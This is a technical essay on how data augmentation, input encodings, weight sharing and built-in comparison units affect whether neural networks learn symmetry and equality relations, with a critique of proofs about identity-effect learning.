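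The proof generalises the argument about twin runs. Rotating a network's input has the same effect as changing its weights in a corresponding way. On augmented data, the changed weights have the same error as the original ones, so a run that starts from the changed weights ends at the original run's final weights, changed in the same way. If the distribution of random starting weights is symmetric under this change, so is the distribution of weights at every step of training.

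The argument works only if the distribution of starting weights is symmetric and the architecture allows the changed weights whenever it allows the original ones. Fully connected networks meet the second condition. A convolutional network meets it for quarter turns if a quarter turn preserves the shape of its filters. If a filter includes some corners and leaves out others, a quarter turn can move a weight to a position the filter lacks, and then the twin run does not exist.

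Nordenfors and Flinth tested both conditions with three ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks. They trained the networks for ten passes through the MNIST handwritten digits with random quarter turns, then tested them on the digits and on greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10. The score is again the number of the four rotated versions that get the same class as the upright image.

| Filters | Starting weights | Digits | Photographs |
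|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric shape | Symmetric | 3.97 | 3.89 |
| Asymmetric shape | Symmetric | 3.96 | 3.82 |
| Asymmetric shape | Not symmetric | 3.91 | 3.66 |

The ensembles rank in the order the theorem predicts, and they differ more on photographs, which the networks had never seen in any orientation. On photographs, a finer measure, the divergence between the class probabilities for an image and its rotated copies, was about 16 times as large for the last ensemble as for the first. Even so, the ensembles that violate the conditions are closer to invariant than the theory explains. Nordenfors and Flinth suggest that the asymmetric filters are nearly symmetric, because they differ from symmetric ones only in a few corners. The last ensemble also became more invariant during training. They take this as a hint that training on augmented data may make an asymmetric distribution of weights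 more symmetric, but they have not proved it.

If the group is known, averaging a single network's ratings over all rotated copies of the input gives exact invariance and takes much less computation than training 1,000 networks. An ensemble makes more sense when it is also useful for another reason, such as estimating a prediction's uncertainty from how much the members disagree.

The choice between augmentation and a purpose-built architecture may matter less for large ensembles than it seems. *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) proves that, at infinite width, ordinary networks trained with augmentation converge to networks with the symmetry built in. In tests with finite networks on MNIST, ensembles of the two kinds of network produced more similar outputs as the ensembles grew, even on unfamiliar inputs.

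### Getting the average from one run

In *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026) tried to get the benefits of an ensemble from a single training run. They studied networks that learn a probability distribution over their weights instead of one value for each. For each input, such a network draws several sets of weights and averages the results. They proved that if the distribution starts out symmetric, gradient descent on fully augmented data keeps it symmetric, so the exact average over the whole distribution respects the symmetry. With T draws, the sampling error should shrink like 1/√T, an exponent of −0.5. The exponents measured in their experiments were close to this, between −0.45 and −0.66.

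The gains in practice were modest. The networks were trained on 5,000 clothing images in four orientations each. With ordinary training, 92.7% of predictions matched the most common prediction across rotations of the same image, and accuracy was 79.0%. The best method, which first trains a narrow network and then widens it with rotated copies of its filters, raised agreement to 96.8% and accuracy to 80.0%.

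When they used the optimiser AdamW, symmetrising the network early in training made it less invariant at the end. They attribute this to AdamW's separate rescaling of each weight. That explanation seems incomplete, because a quarter turn only reorders the weights in their networks, and Adam's rescaling works the same way whatever order the weights are in. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) confirms that Adam keeps a distribution of weights symmetric under permutations if it starts that way, provided that the error on each batch is symmetric, interchangeable weights share the same settings, the optimiser's running averages start at zero, and the stopping rule does not depend on the order of the weights. Random batches of rotated images usually violate the first condition, so batch noise that Adam magnifies is a plausible cause.

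The condition on stopping also matters for the puzzle. If someone trains until YY happens to score above YZ, or keeps only the runs in which it does, YY will be ahead every time, but only because selecting by their scores makes the two words part of the data, as it does in tuning.

*Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (Huang, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) tests a method that needs less computation. It averages the weights a network passes through near the end of one run. Late in training, random batches keep the weights moving around a good solution, and averaging cancels part of this movement. Huang and colleagues derived a bound on the resulting gain in symmetry for very wide, well-trained networks. They found gains in seven kinds of model across five image collections, and in a task involving rotating molecules. But the method can only average out variation that occurs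 within the run. Without a penalty, columns 51 and 52 in the puzzle never move, so their average is their starting value.

### What a single network need not do

Even in a perfectly symmetric ensemble, an individual member need not give an image and its rotated copy the same rating. Its trained weights need not be symmetric, and its layers need not be designed to respect rotations. The theorems constrain only how often each kind of member occurs. If the map τ is its own inverse, a member is equally likely to rate w 0.3 above τ(w) or 0.3 below it. In the Ising experiment, the average was almost perfectly symmetric, although the networks in it violated the symmetry by 82%.

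Nordenfors and Flinth (2025), in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, asked what would make a single network symmetric. If its weights start out exactly symmetric, full augmentation keeps them so. But the symmetric state can be unstable, in which case a small departure from it may grow during training. To prevent this, they penalized only the part of the weights that breaks the symmetry. They proved that a strong enough penalty makes this part shrink exponentially, under some assumptions about how smooth the error is.

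An experiment tested the idea on MNIST digits with quarter turns, using 30 runs for each of four penalty strengths from 0.0001 to 100. At a strength of 1, networks trained on augmented data stayed close to symmetric, while those trained on the original data drifted considerably from symmetry. At a strength of 0.0001, the networks trained on augmented data drifted too.

In the puzzle, the part of C that breaks the symmetry is the difference between columns 51 and 52. The training words neither increase nor decrease this difference, so any penalty above zero will eventually remove it if the step size is small enough. With rotated images, the data can push the weights away from symmetry, so the penalty has to be strong enough to counteract that.

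## How the encoding of inputs decides the outcome

The matrix that swaps final Y and Z depends on the encoding, so the theorem can apply to the same words and network with one encoding but not with another.

### One swap, three matrices

The swap doesn't change the first letter, so only its effect on the second letter's vector matters. The table uses an alphabet of A, Y and Z, and each letter's vector has three entries. The matrix in each row leaves A's vector unchanged and swaps the vectors of Y and Z.

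| Encoding | A | Y | Z | Rows of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) |
| Orthonormal | (2, 2, 1)/3 | (1, −2, 2)/3 | (2, −1, −2)/3 | (8, −1, 4)/9, (−1, 8, 4)/9, (4, 4, −7)/9 |
| Overlapping | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) |

With one-hot encoding the matrix is a permutation, which gradient descent, Adam and both common penalties all preserve.

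Orthonormal vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Brugiapaglia and colleagues draw them from the Haar distribution, which makes all orthogonal matrices equally likely, and call the result the Haar encoding. If y and z are the vectors of the two letters, the reflection I − (y − z)(y − z)ᵀ swaps them. Gradient descent and the squared penalty preserve this symmetry. Adam and the absolute-value penalty are not guaranteed to, because their guarantee covers only signed permutations and a random reflection is almost never one.

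The third matrix is neither a permutation nor a reflection. A shares an active position with Y but not with Z, so the inner product of A with Y is 1 and with Z is 0. Orthogonal matrices preserve inner products, so none can keep A in place while turning Y into Z. The result for all invertible matrices doesn't apply either, because it requires a unique best fit and there isn't one here. The theory therefore makes no prediction about YY and YZ for this encoding.

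Overlap does not always have this effect. If A, Y and Z are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), every pair overlaps in one position, yet exchanging the first two coordinates swaps Y and Z and leaves A unchanged. If the letters' vectors form a basis of the space, the swap is orthogonal exactly when Y and Z have the same length and the same inner product with every other letter. Random overlapping vectors for 26 letters hardly ever meet that condition, and they may not even be linearly independent. If each letter has three randomly placed 1s among 26 positions, at least one position is 0 for every letter about 70% of the time. The 26 vectors are then linearly dependent, and there may be no matrix that exchanges Y and Z and keeps the other letters in place.

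### Two-letter words under three encodings

Tupper and Shahriari ran the first experiment of this kind in 2016. They trained networks on the 24 doubled words from AA to XX, rated 1, and 48 random mismatched words from the same letters, rated 0. The networks had one to three hidden layers of 256 to 1,024 units, and each experiment was repeated 40 times.

With one-hot encoding, a network with one hidden layer rated AA near 1 but YY and ZZ only around 0.3 on average. Mismatched words containing Y or Z scored between about 0.3 and 0.5. Adding layers made no difference. One third of the words in the training data were good, which is close to 0.3, so the networks may have been outputting roughly that share. Their training method, L-BFGS, estimates curvature from recent gradients, which it combines using only their inner products. Permuting the inputs does not change those inner products, so the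 theorem covers this failure.

Tupper and Shahriari also tried a distributed encoding, in which each letter is a random string of 26 bits. The networks now rated YY and ZZ above 0.5, but they rated YZ and ZY just as high, so they still did not distinguish identical pairs of these letters from non-identical ones.

In their 2021 experiment, Brugiapaglia and colleagues again used 24 doubled and 48 mismatched words, 40 trials, and networks with one to three hidden layers, now with 256 units each. They trained by gradient descent for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) and compared three encodings: one-hot, Haar, and a distributed encoding with exactly three active bits per letter. They drew new mismatched words and new random vectors for every trial, but used the same sequence of 40 data sets for every encoding and network.

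With one-hot and Haar encodings, the ratings of unseen words showed no discernible pattern. With the three-active-bit encoding, the networks on average rated YY and ZZ above YZ and ZY at every depth, but the ratings were still well away from 1 for the good words and 0 for the bad ones. The encodings ranked in the same order for recurrent networks, though the effect was weaker.

These networks used the activation max(0, x), which has no derivative at 0. Brugiapaglia and colleagues list this as a departure from their theorem, but it seems harmless. The two runs compared in the proof have identical first-layer outputs, so any fixed rule for the derivative at 0 gives both runs the same gradient.

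The Haar failure is more instructive than the one-hot failure. Marcus attributed the one-hot failure to input units that are always 0 in training. That explanation doesn't cover the Haar encoding, where practically every unit is nonzero for every letter. Training therefore adjusts every weight, and the networks still fail. Brugiapaglia and colleagues had already observed this in 2020, with networks trained by Adam for 500 epochs. They counted the result as agreement with their theory, but the theory guarantees nothing for Adam under a reflection, so the result is better read as a sign that the failure extends to cases the proof doesn't cover.

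It is unclear why distributed encodings failed in 2016 and partly succeeded later, because the two experiments differ in activation function, training method and number of active bits, and no one has varied these separately. The number of active bits is a plausible cause. Two random 26-bit strings have about 13 active bits each and share 6 or 7 of them, so all letters have rather similar encodings. With three active bits per letter, two letters share one or more only about a third of the time.

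### Inside and outside the span

The *span* of a set of vectors contains every vector that can be made by scaling and adding them. Let X be the span of the training letters' vectors. Any new letter's vector v splits in exactly one way into v = p + q, where p lies in X and q is perpendicular to X.

Suppose that the learner is invariant under orthogonal matrices, as gradient descent from a normally distributed start is. Choose an orthogonal matrix T that keeps every vector in X in place and sends q to some other vector q′ of the same length, also perpendicular to X. Apply T to the second letter only. The training words do not change, so the theorem applies, and for any first letter u the learner must give

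(u, p + q) and (u, p + q′)

the same rating. Now let the first letter be p + q as well. The first word is then a doubled letter and the second is a mismatched pair, and the learner cannot tell them apart.

The same reasoning applies to whole inputs. The part of an input outside the span of the training inputs can affect a rotation-invariant learner's rating only through that part's length. If the learner starts from random weights, this holds for the distribution of a single input's rating. For several inputs in the same run, the angles between their outside parts also matter, because the ratings of inputs with nearly parallel outside parts depend on nearly the same untrained weights. If the outside parts of a word's two letters are q₁ and q₂, their combined squared length is ‖q₁‖² + ‖q₂‖², which depends only on the two lengths and not on whether q₁ equals q₂.

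Under one-hot and Haar encodings, Y and Z are perpendicular to all 24 training letters, so p = 0 for both and they lie entirely outside the span of those letters. With three active bits, a new letter shares a bit with about 8 of the 24 training letters, and typically about nine tenths of its squared length lies inside the span. The inside parts of the two letters in an input are equal if the letter is doubled and almost always differ if the letters are different, so the evidence of sameness now lies in the span, where training has shaped the weights.

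A learner simple enough to solve by hand shows what this can achieve. Give each letter four entries, let A = (1, 0, 0, 0) and B = (0, 1, 0, 0), and let the learner have one weight for each product of an entry of the first letter with an entry of the second. That makes 16 weights, all starting at 0. Train by gradient descent on AA and BB with rating 1, and AB and BA with rating 0. Each training word makes exactly one product nonzero, so training sets two weights to 1 and leaves the others at 0. The rating of a word with letters u and v is then

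u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

which is the inner product of the two inside parts. The learner has no built-in comparison, and rotating the second letter's vector throughout leaves its training unchanged.

| Y | Z | Rating of YY | Rating of YZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.36 |

In the second row, the learner ranks the two words correctly but gives YY only 0.36, much like the partial success in the experiment. It also rates the bad word YA higher than YY, at 0.6. In the third row, both letters overlap with A by the same amount, so their inside parts are equal and the overlap doesn't help the learner.

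All of this relies on each letter having the same vector in both positions. If each position had its own independent random vectors, swapping the second-position vectors of Y and Z would give an equally likely encoding and leave every training vector unchanged. No learner could then rate YY above YZ on average.

### How much overlap is enough

Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units to judge whether two random 10-entry vectors were the same. They tested it on vectors not used in training. It beat chance almost immediately and became nearly perfect after more than 1,000 training examples. It learned faster when they first adjusted the vectors to encode several yes-or-no properties, comparable to colour or shape.

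Geiger and colleagues attribute the success to having no dead input units, because random vectors are nonzero everywhere and so every weight gets trained. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the Haar vectors are also random and nonzero everywhere. The span of the training vectors explains both results. Ten linearly independent vectors span a 10-dimensional space, and Geiger and colleagues trained on far more than ten, so any new vector lay within the span. The Haar encoding gives the 26 letters perpendicular vectors in 26 dimensions, so the two unseen letters lie entirely outside the span of the other 24.

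A new vector can succeed with much less of its length inside the span. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, used vectors with independent normal entries, scaled to a length of about 1. Two such vectors with d entries have an inner product of typical size 1/√d, so they are nearly perpendicular but not quite. The experiments varied the number of training symbols, L, and the *richness* of training, meaning how far training changes the network's internal representations. For rich training, a heuristic calculation gives the accuracy on unseen symbols as approximately

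1/2 + 1/2 Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This works out at 91% for three training symbols and 97% for five. The dimension d does not appear in it, and the richest networks matched the prediction closely in simulations.

In 64 dimensions, the span of five training symbols captures on average only 5/64, or 8%, of a new symbol's squared length. The trained weights explain how so little can be enough. In a rich network, the units that signal "different" end up with opposite weights, a and −a, for the two symbols u and v. Such a unit computes a·u − a·v, which is 0 whenever u = v. If gradient descent built up a, then a lies almost entirely in the span, so the unit responds almost entirely to the parts of u and v inside the span. These networks have no bias terms, so doubling or halving an input never changes which side of the decision boundary it falls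 on, and small inside parts work as well as large ones.

With *lazy* training, the weights stay close to their random starting values, which also respond to the outside part. Tong and Pehlevan prove an upper bound on the error of such a network that shrinks like exp(−L/d²), which suggests that the network may need a number of symbols proportional to d². In simulations, lazy networks did need many more symbols, and they performed worse in higher dimensions. Since d independent symbols already span the whole space, success requires more than having new symbols inside the span. Brugiapaglia and colleagues did not vary richness, so their networks' partial success with three active bits may reflect the training method as well as the encoding of the letters.

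### Doubled inputs that encode no letter

An overlapping encoding helps with letters whose vectors have a nonzero component in the span of the training letters' vectors. Brugiapaglia and colleagues construct inputs on which the network must fail, which shows that the encoding does not help with every vector.

1. Encode the 26 letters as any vectors with at least 26 entries, and train only on words made from 24 of them. The span X then has at most 24 dimensions, so at least two perpendicular directions remain free.
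2. Choose vectors α and β along two such directions. They must have the same length, or no orthogonal matrix could exchange them.
3. Let T be an orthogonal matrix that keeps X in place and exchanges α and β, and let τ apply T to the second letter.
4. The training words do not change under τ, and τ turns (α, α) into (α, β). A learner that is invariant under orthogonal matrices must rate the two inputs alike.

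At least one of the two ratings is therefore wrong. Brugiapaglia and colleagues call the result an adversarial example, meaning an input designed to make a model err where a person would not. The construction works for the encoding with three active bits, where the theorem did not apply to YY and YZ. One free direction is enough, because a reflection can turn (α, α) into (α, −α). With Adam, the argument requires T to be a signed permutation, so it works only for some encodings, such as those in which two positions are 0 in every training letter.

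They raise the obvious objection that α and β encode no letters, so (α, α) is not a word and there is no fact about whether it is good. This seems right for a system that looks up each typed letter in a fixed table, because no user can enter α. It is less convincing when inputs are measurements, such as sound or pixel values, or when someone may later add a letter and give it the vector α.

The construction limits what we can conclude from good test scores. In 64 dimensions, a rich network trained by gradient descent on ten symbols can judge nearly all random new pairs correctly, yet it cannot distinguish (α, α) from (α, β). Random test symbols don't reveal this failure because they almost never lie entirely outside the span. The network has learned to compare only the parts of two vectors that resemble its training symbols.

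### Handwritten digits and a classifier stopped early

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the encoding, but Brugiapaglia and colleagues also tested one that a network had learned. They trained a convolutional network to classify the MNIST digits and used its ten output probabilities for each image, one per digit, as the image's vector. A second network received the vectors of two images and judged whether they showed the same digit.

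The second network trained only on the digits 0 to 7. Brugiapaglia and colleagues took ten images of each digit that the classifier had not trained on, and formed 800 matching and 1,600 mismatched pairs. They then tested the second network on pairs containing an 8 or a 9, and on new images of the digits 0 to 7, again over 40 trials.

They compared two versions of the classifier. One trained for 12 epochs, which gave the lowest test error in a 100-epoch run. Its output was close to one-hot, with nearly all the probability on one digit. The other trained for only one epoch and spread its probabilities more widely.

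The worse classifier led to better judgements about 8 and 9 at every depth of the second network. The best results came with one hidden layer, when the network gave high ratings to 88 and 99. With the better classifier and three hidden layers, the pattern was barely visible. New images of familiar digits caused no trouble in either case. Brugiapaglia and colleagues also tried pairs of images on which the classifier had trained. Its outputs for those images were even closer to one-hot, and generalisation was harder still.

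The span argument fits these results. If an under-trained classifier gives an 8 some probability of being a 3 or a 5, and a 9 some probability of being a 4 or a 7, the vectors for the two new digits have different values in the positions for familiar digits. A confident classifier removes most of the probability from those positions. The fit is only approximate because the classifier's probabilities are never exactly 0, so no direction is completely unconstrained.

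This result is harder to interpret than the one for letters, for two reasons. First, the classifier had trained on 8s and 9s, so they were new only to the second network. Second, noisier outputs create overlap, but they also turn the 80 training images into 80 distinct vectors, whereas a confident classifier produces little more than eight, each repeated ten times. The greater variety may also have helped, and the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the overlap.

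### Copying syllables

Linguists face the same question about encodings when they ask how far speakers extend reduplication. Prickett, Traylor and Pater (2022), in *Learning reduplication with a neural network that lacks explicit variables*, trained a recurrent network to turn a syllable such as *ba* into *baba*. They encoded each speech sound, or segment, as a list of features, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, each with value 1 or −1. They then tested the network on three kinds of new syllable and counted a run as a success only if every output feature had the right sign.

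| What is new in the test | Example | Successes without dropout | Successes with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| The syllable | *da*, after training on *di* and *ba* | 22 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| A segment | *d*, after training on *t* and *b* | 6 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| A feature value | *n*, after training without nasal sounds | None | None |

A new segment is a new combination of familiar feature values, like a letter whose three active bits also occur in other letters. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Prickett and colleagues suggest that dropout helps by sometimes hiding the feature that separates *t* from *d*, so that the network in effect trains on a sound that could be either. They did not test this explanation.

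Brugiapaglia and colleagues compare the failure on new feature values to one-hot encoding, where a bit is always 0 in training. The comparison is inexact because nasality was −1 in training, not 0, so the data did train its weights, although a feature that never varies gives the network no more information than a constant would. The task also required the network to output the value 1 for nasality, and a network that always outputs −1 there fits every training syllable perfectly. This makes the task closer to Marcus's copying experiment, where every training string ended in 0, than to the puzzle about YY and YZ.

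Familiarity with feature values also explains a result about infants. In a 1999 experiment by Marcus and colleagues, seven-month-olds heard three-syllable strings with an ABA or ABB pattern and later listened longer to strings of new syllables that broke the pattern. Prickett and colleagues' network likewise made larger errors on strings that broke the pattern, by a small but statistically significant margin (0.52 against 0.49 in the first experiment). It did so only after pretraining on random syllables, which had no systematic repetition but included every feature value in the test.

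Whether people do better than the network depends on how the mind encodes sounds. Hebrew speakers extend their rule against identical consonants at the start of a root to the sound *th* in "thin", which Hebrew lacks. The linguist Iris Berent and colleagues took this as generalisation to a new feature value, because they described the sound with a feature called "wide". Prickett and colleagues reply that standard feature systems lack this feature and describe *th* entirely with values found in native Hebrew sounds. On that description, Hebrew speakers have only generalised to a new segment, as the network often did. Prickett and colleagues know of no experiment that settles whether people can generalise to a new feature value. Such an experiment would be hard to design, because children stop reliably hearing most unfamiliar sound contrasts at an early age.

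*Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) revisits Marcus's copying task and argues that a network can also generalise by exploiting the correspondence between positions, if it uses the same convolutional weights at each one.

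## Shared weights and built-in comparison

In the feedforward networks from the letter experiments, each position in a word has its own weights, so what the first layer learns about A as a first letter does not carry over to A as a second letter. Recurrent networks multiply each letter's vector by the same matrix at every position. With this *weight sharing*, the argument that ties YY to YZ no longer applies, although two published theorems state that the tie remains.

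### What a shared matrix changes

Let u and v be the vectors of a word's two letters. A feedforward network starts from C₁u + C₂v, where C₁ and C₂ are the left and right halves of C. Exchanging two columns of C₂ is enough to compensate for a swap of final Y and Z. A recurrent network has a single matrix C for both letters:

r = f(B, Cu, Cv)

Exchanging the columns for Y and Z now affects both letters. No change to C can undo a swap of final Y and Z alone, unless the two columns are equal.

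The earlier proofs about optimisers, penalties and starting values still work if the swap is made in both positions. If T exchanges the vectors of Y and Z, applying it to both letters gives f(B, CTu, CTv), which is the rating that the original word gets from a network with matrix CT. But this swap turns YY into ZZ and YZ into ZY, so it doesn't relate the rating of YY to that of YZ.

If any rearrangement of the unseen letters has to apply to both positions at once, only one of the 25 orbits changes. The orbit of 484 words made only of unseen letters splits into two, one containing the 22 doubled words and the other the 462 mismatched ones.

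Weight sharing also gives one-hot letters some overlap. Before training, C turns each letter into a random column of numbers, using the same column for Y in both positions. The rest of the network therefore receives random vectors that are only nearly perpendicular, much like the symbols in Tong and Pehlevan's experiments. With separate weights, Y would have unrelated random vectors as a first and second letter, so nothing would mark YY as a repetition.

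### An error in two published proofs

Brugiapaglia and colleagues state in Theorem 5 that recurrent networks trained by stochastic gradient descent are invariant under the swap of final Y and Z. The ratings of YY and YZ would then have the same distribution. The theorem requires T to be orthogonal and symmetric and to leave every letter in the training words unchanged. It also requires C and CT to have the same starting distribution, with no penalty on C. One-hot encoding with a normally distributed start meets all of these conditions.

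The proof correctly shows that the trained matrices C and CT have the same distribution. Its last line then replaces f(B, Cu, Cv) with f(B, Cu, CTv), which changes C to CT for the second letter but not for the first. Equality in distribution does not justify that step. For example, if X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, then X and −X have the same distribution, but X − X is always 0, whereas X − (−X) is 2 or −2.

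A network that measures the distance between the two letters is a counterexample:

f(B, Cu, Cv) = ‖Cu − Cv‖²

It rates YY at 0 in every run. Its rating of YZ is the squared distance between two columns that training never changes, which is positive with probability 1. (Here a low number means "good", but 1 − f works just as well.) This function is differentiable and meets the theorem's other conditions, so the theorem is false as stated.

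The claimed equality also fails for a network with no built-in comparison, one that only adds the two letters. Let the rating be a·(Cu + Cv) + b, where training sets the vector a and the number b, and write s and t for the products of a with the columns for Y and Z. Then YY has the rating 2s + b, and YZ has s + t + b. Once a and b are fixed, s and t are independent random numbers with the same spread, so the rating of YY has a standard deviation √2 times that of YZ. The two averages are still equal, so an experiment that reports only averages would not show the difference.

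*Generalization Limits of Graph Neural Networks in Identity Effects Learning* repeats the step in its Theorem 3.1. It represents a word as a graph of two connected nodes, one for each letter. Each node combines its own letter with its neighbour's, so the first layer computes Gu + Hv at one node and Gv + Hu at the other, where G and H are trained matrices. These differ by (G − H)(u − v). A network that outputs the squared length of this difference again gives 0 for YY and a positive number for YZ. Theorem 3.3 then states that xY and xZ get the same rating, in distribution, for every first letter x, which is false when x is Y or Z.

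For the other 24 first letters the statement is true. If T leaves u unchanged, then CTu = Cu, so replacing C with CT in both places changes only the second letter, and the last step of the proof is valid. That step also requires B and C to be considered together. The argument about twin runs meets this requirement, since swapping the two unused columns at the start changes nothing else during training. So AY and AZ have the same distribution of ratings. Both are bad words, so this tie doesn't force a mistake.

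These objections come from a new check of the proofs, and two brief searches found no correction or reply in the literature. The claim still appears in the abstract of *Generalization Limits of Graph Neural Networks in Identity Effects Learning* as published in *Neural Networks* in 2025. The error does not affect the theorems about feedforward networks, where each position has its own columns.

### Recurrent and graph networks failed anyway

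Brugiapaglia and colleagues tested long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), recurrent networks with gates that control what they keep from earlier inputs. The networks had one to three layers of 32 units and were trained on the same 40 data sets as the feedforward networks, but with Adam for 1,000 epochs and heavy dropout.

The LSTMs showed no sign of having learned the rule with one-hot or Haar encodings. Their ratings of unseen words tended to be nearer 0, while the feedforward networks' ratings were nearer 0.5. The encoding with three active bits had only a weak advantage, and its test error was consistently the lowest of the three only when the LSTM had a single layer.

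On handwritten digits, LSTMs that received the under-trained classifier's outputs rated 88 and 99 highly. They also gave higher ratings to the other pairs containing an 8 or a 9, so part of the apparent success was a general upward shift in ratings.

The graph networks in *Generalization Limits of Graph Neural Networks in Identity Effects Learning* had one to three layers of 64 units and were trained with Adam for 5,000 epochs, again in 40 runs. They too failed with one-hot and Haar encodings. They did best when each letter had six active bits out of 26, and slightly worse when each letter was a vector of 16 normally distributed numbers. The span of the training letters does not explain this ranking. With the random vectors, the 24 training letters span the whole 16-dimensional space, so Y and Z lie in their span, but with the six-bit encoding they cannot span all 26 dimensions.

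Both papers present the failures with one-hot and Haar encodings as support for their theorems. But the theorems do not hold for YY and YZ, so the failures need another explanation.

### Unseen letters are almost blank

A likely cause is the size of the untrained weights. Under one-hot encoding without a penalty, the weight columns for Y and Z keep their starting values, which had a standard deviation of 0.05 in the LSTM experiment. Adam, with a learning rate of 0.01, could move a trained weight by about 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps. Compared with the columns for trained letters, those for Y and Z may therefore both be close to zero. A network's rating changes continuously with its inputs, so YY and YZ would both get roughly the rating of a blank word, f(B, 0, 0).

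This can happen even in a network with a perfect comparison built in. Suppose the rating is exp(−‖Cu − Cv‖²), which is 1 for every doubled word and less than 1 for all others. Training pushes apart the columns of C for mismatched training letters but leaves the columns for Y and Z at their initial values. If C has h rows and its entries start with standard deviation σ, the average squared distance between those two columns is 2hσ². The table gives the rating of YZ at that distance.

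| Rows of C | Starting standard deviation | Average squared distance | Rating of YZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| 256 | 0.05 | 1.28 | 0.28 |
| 32 | 0.2 | 2.56 | 0.08 |
| 256 | 0.2 | 20.5 | about 10⁻⁹ |

In every row, the network ranks YY above YZ. But if a rating above 0.5 means "good", the network in the first row classifies YZ as good. Whether it classifies YZ correctly depends on the initial distance between two random columns, which is unrelated to the training words.

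A squared penalty on C makes this near-tie exact. Replacing the columns for Y and Z with zeros leaves the training error unchanged and lowers the penalty, so any best fit has zeros there. It then gives all 484 words made of unseen letters the same rating, f(B, 0, 0), whatever f is. The same happens without a penalty if C starts at zero. Theorem 5 excludes penalties on C because its proof does not work for them, but a best fit with such a penalty still rates YY and YZ the same.

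The explanation is less complete for the Haar encoding. With plain gradient descent, training would not change Cy for a letter y perpendicular to all the training letters, but Adam can change it. Even for one-hot letters, the explanation is a conjecture, because neither paper reports the trained weights. Training the same LSTMs with larger starting weights would test it, since the gap between YY and YZ should widen if the conjecture is right.

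One of the graph networks provides indirect evidence. As described, it subtracts one node's final state from the other's and bases its rating on the difference. In a doubled word, both nodes have the same letter and the same neighbour, so their states are identical and the difference is 0. The network must therefore give YY the same rating as AA. If it fits the training words, it gets YY right and can fail only by rating mismatched words such as YZ too high, which would happen if the letters were nearly blank.

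### Adding units that compare

A network designer can also supply the comparison directly. Weyde and Kopparti (2018), in *Feed-Forward Neural Networks Need Inductive Bias to Learn Equality Relations*, reported that ordinary feedforward networks do not reliably detect whether two binary vectors u and v are equal, even with as much training data as possible. They added *differential rectifier units*, here called comparison units, one for each coordinate. Each unit computes the absolute difference |uᵢ − vᵢ|, so every unit outputs 0 if the vectors are equal.

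A follow-up, *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019), tested whether changes to the network or the data could make the comparison units unnecessary. In the basic task, half the pairs were equal, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The networks trained on 75% of the pairs, fitted them perfectly, and were tested on the rest, with ten runs per condition. The comparison units fed either into the hidden layer as extra inputs or into the layer after it.

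| Task | No comparison units | Units as extra inputs | Units beside the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, 10 bits | 51% | 65% | 100% |
| Equality, 10 bits, with test vectors also in unequal training pairs | 52% | 87% | 100% |
| Equality, 3 bits, five hidden layers | 61% | 73% | 100% |
| Which of two binary numbers is larger | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| Whether one vector is the other reversed | 50% | 55% | 58% |
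| Whether the number of 1s is even | 51% | 55% | 62% |

The plain networks' accuracy stayed between 48% and 55% for vectors of 2 to 100 bits. Wider hidden layers did not help, and extra depth helped only a little. The abstract gives 61% as the highest accuracy without comparison units, but the text reports up to 68% when 95% of the pairs were available for training. With comparison units beside the hidden layer, 10% of the data was enough for perfect accuracy.

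The placement of the comparison units determines how much the network has left to learn. If they sit beside the hidden layer, they connect almost directly to the output, and the network only has to learn that any nonzero difference counts against equality. If they are extra inputs, the network mixes them with the original bits, which it can use to memorise training pairs instead.

The last two rows show how specific the built-in knowledge is. Checking whether one vector is the reverse of the other also tests equality, but it requires comparing the first bit of one vector with the last bit of the other. The units compare bits in the same position, so they add only a few percentage points.

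A learner with comparison units is not invariant under a swap of Y and Z in the second position. The units' connections to the input are fixed, so training cannot adjust them to compensate for relabelling only the second letter. Relabelling both letters just reorders the units. Comparison units therefore allow a network to treat YY and YZ differently, as weight sharing does.

They would still not fully solve the one-hot puzzle. For YY, every unit outputs 0, as for AA. For YZ, the units for Y and Z both output 1, but they output 0 for every training word, so their outgoing weights keep their random starting values. The network learns that a difference in the position for A or G makes a word bad, but this training doesn't carry over to the positions for Y and Z. Adding up all the differences with one shared weight would fix this, because training on any mismatched word would then adjust the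 weight applied to YZ. The binary vectors in these experiments avoid the problem, since each bit differs in many training pairs.

### Learning equality without comparison units

For the same reason, rating impossibility does not explain why the plain networks failed on binary vectors. With thousands of pairs of 10-bit vectors, every input varies and the training vectors span the whole space. Geiger and colleagues trained an ordinary network on random real vectors of the same length, and it did learn equality. They searched over many training settings and reported the best one. Their network never trained on the same example twice, while the binary networks went through a fixed data set 20 times. The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters, but Geiger and colleagues' result is enough to reject the general claim that feedforward networks need comparison units to learn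 equality.

Their paper also gives weights that solve the task. For each coordinate, one hidden unit computes max(0, uᵢ − vᵢ) and another computes max(0, vᵢ − uᵢ). The two add up to |uᵢ − vᵢ|, the output of a comparison unit. A plain network with 20 hidden units can therefore compute exactly what comparison units compute for 10-entry vectors.

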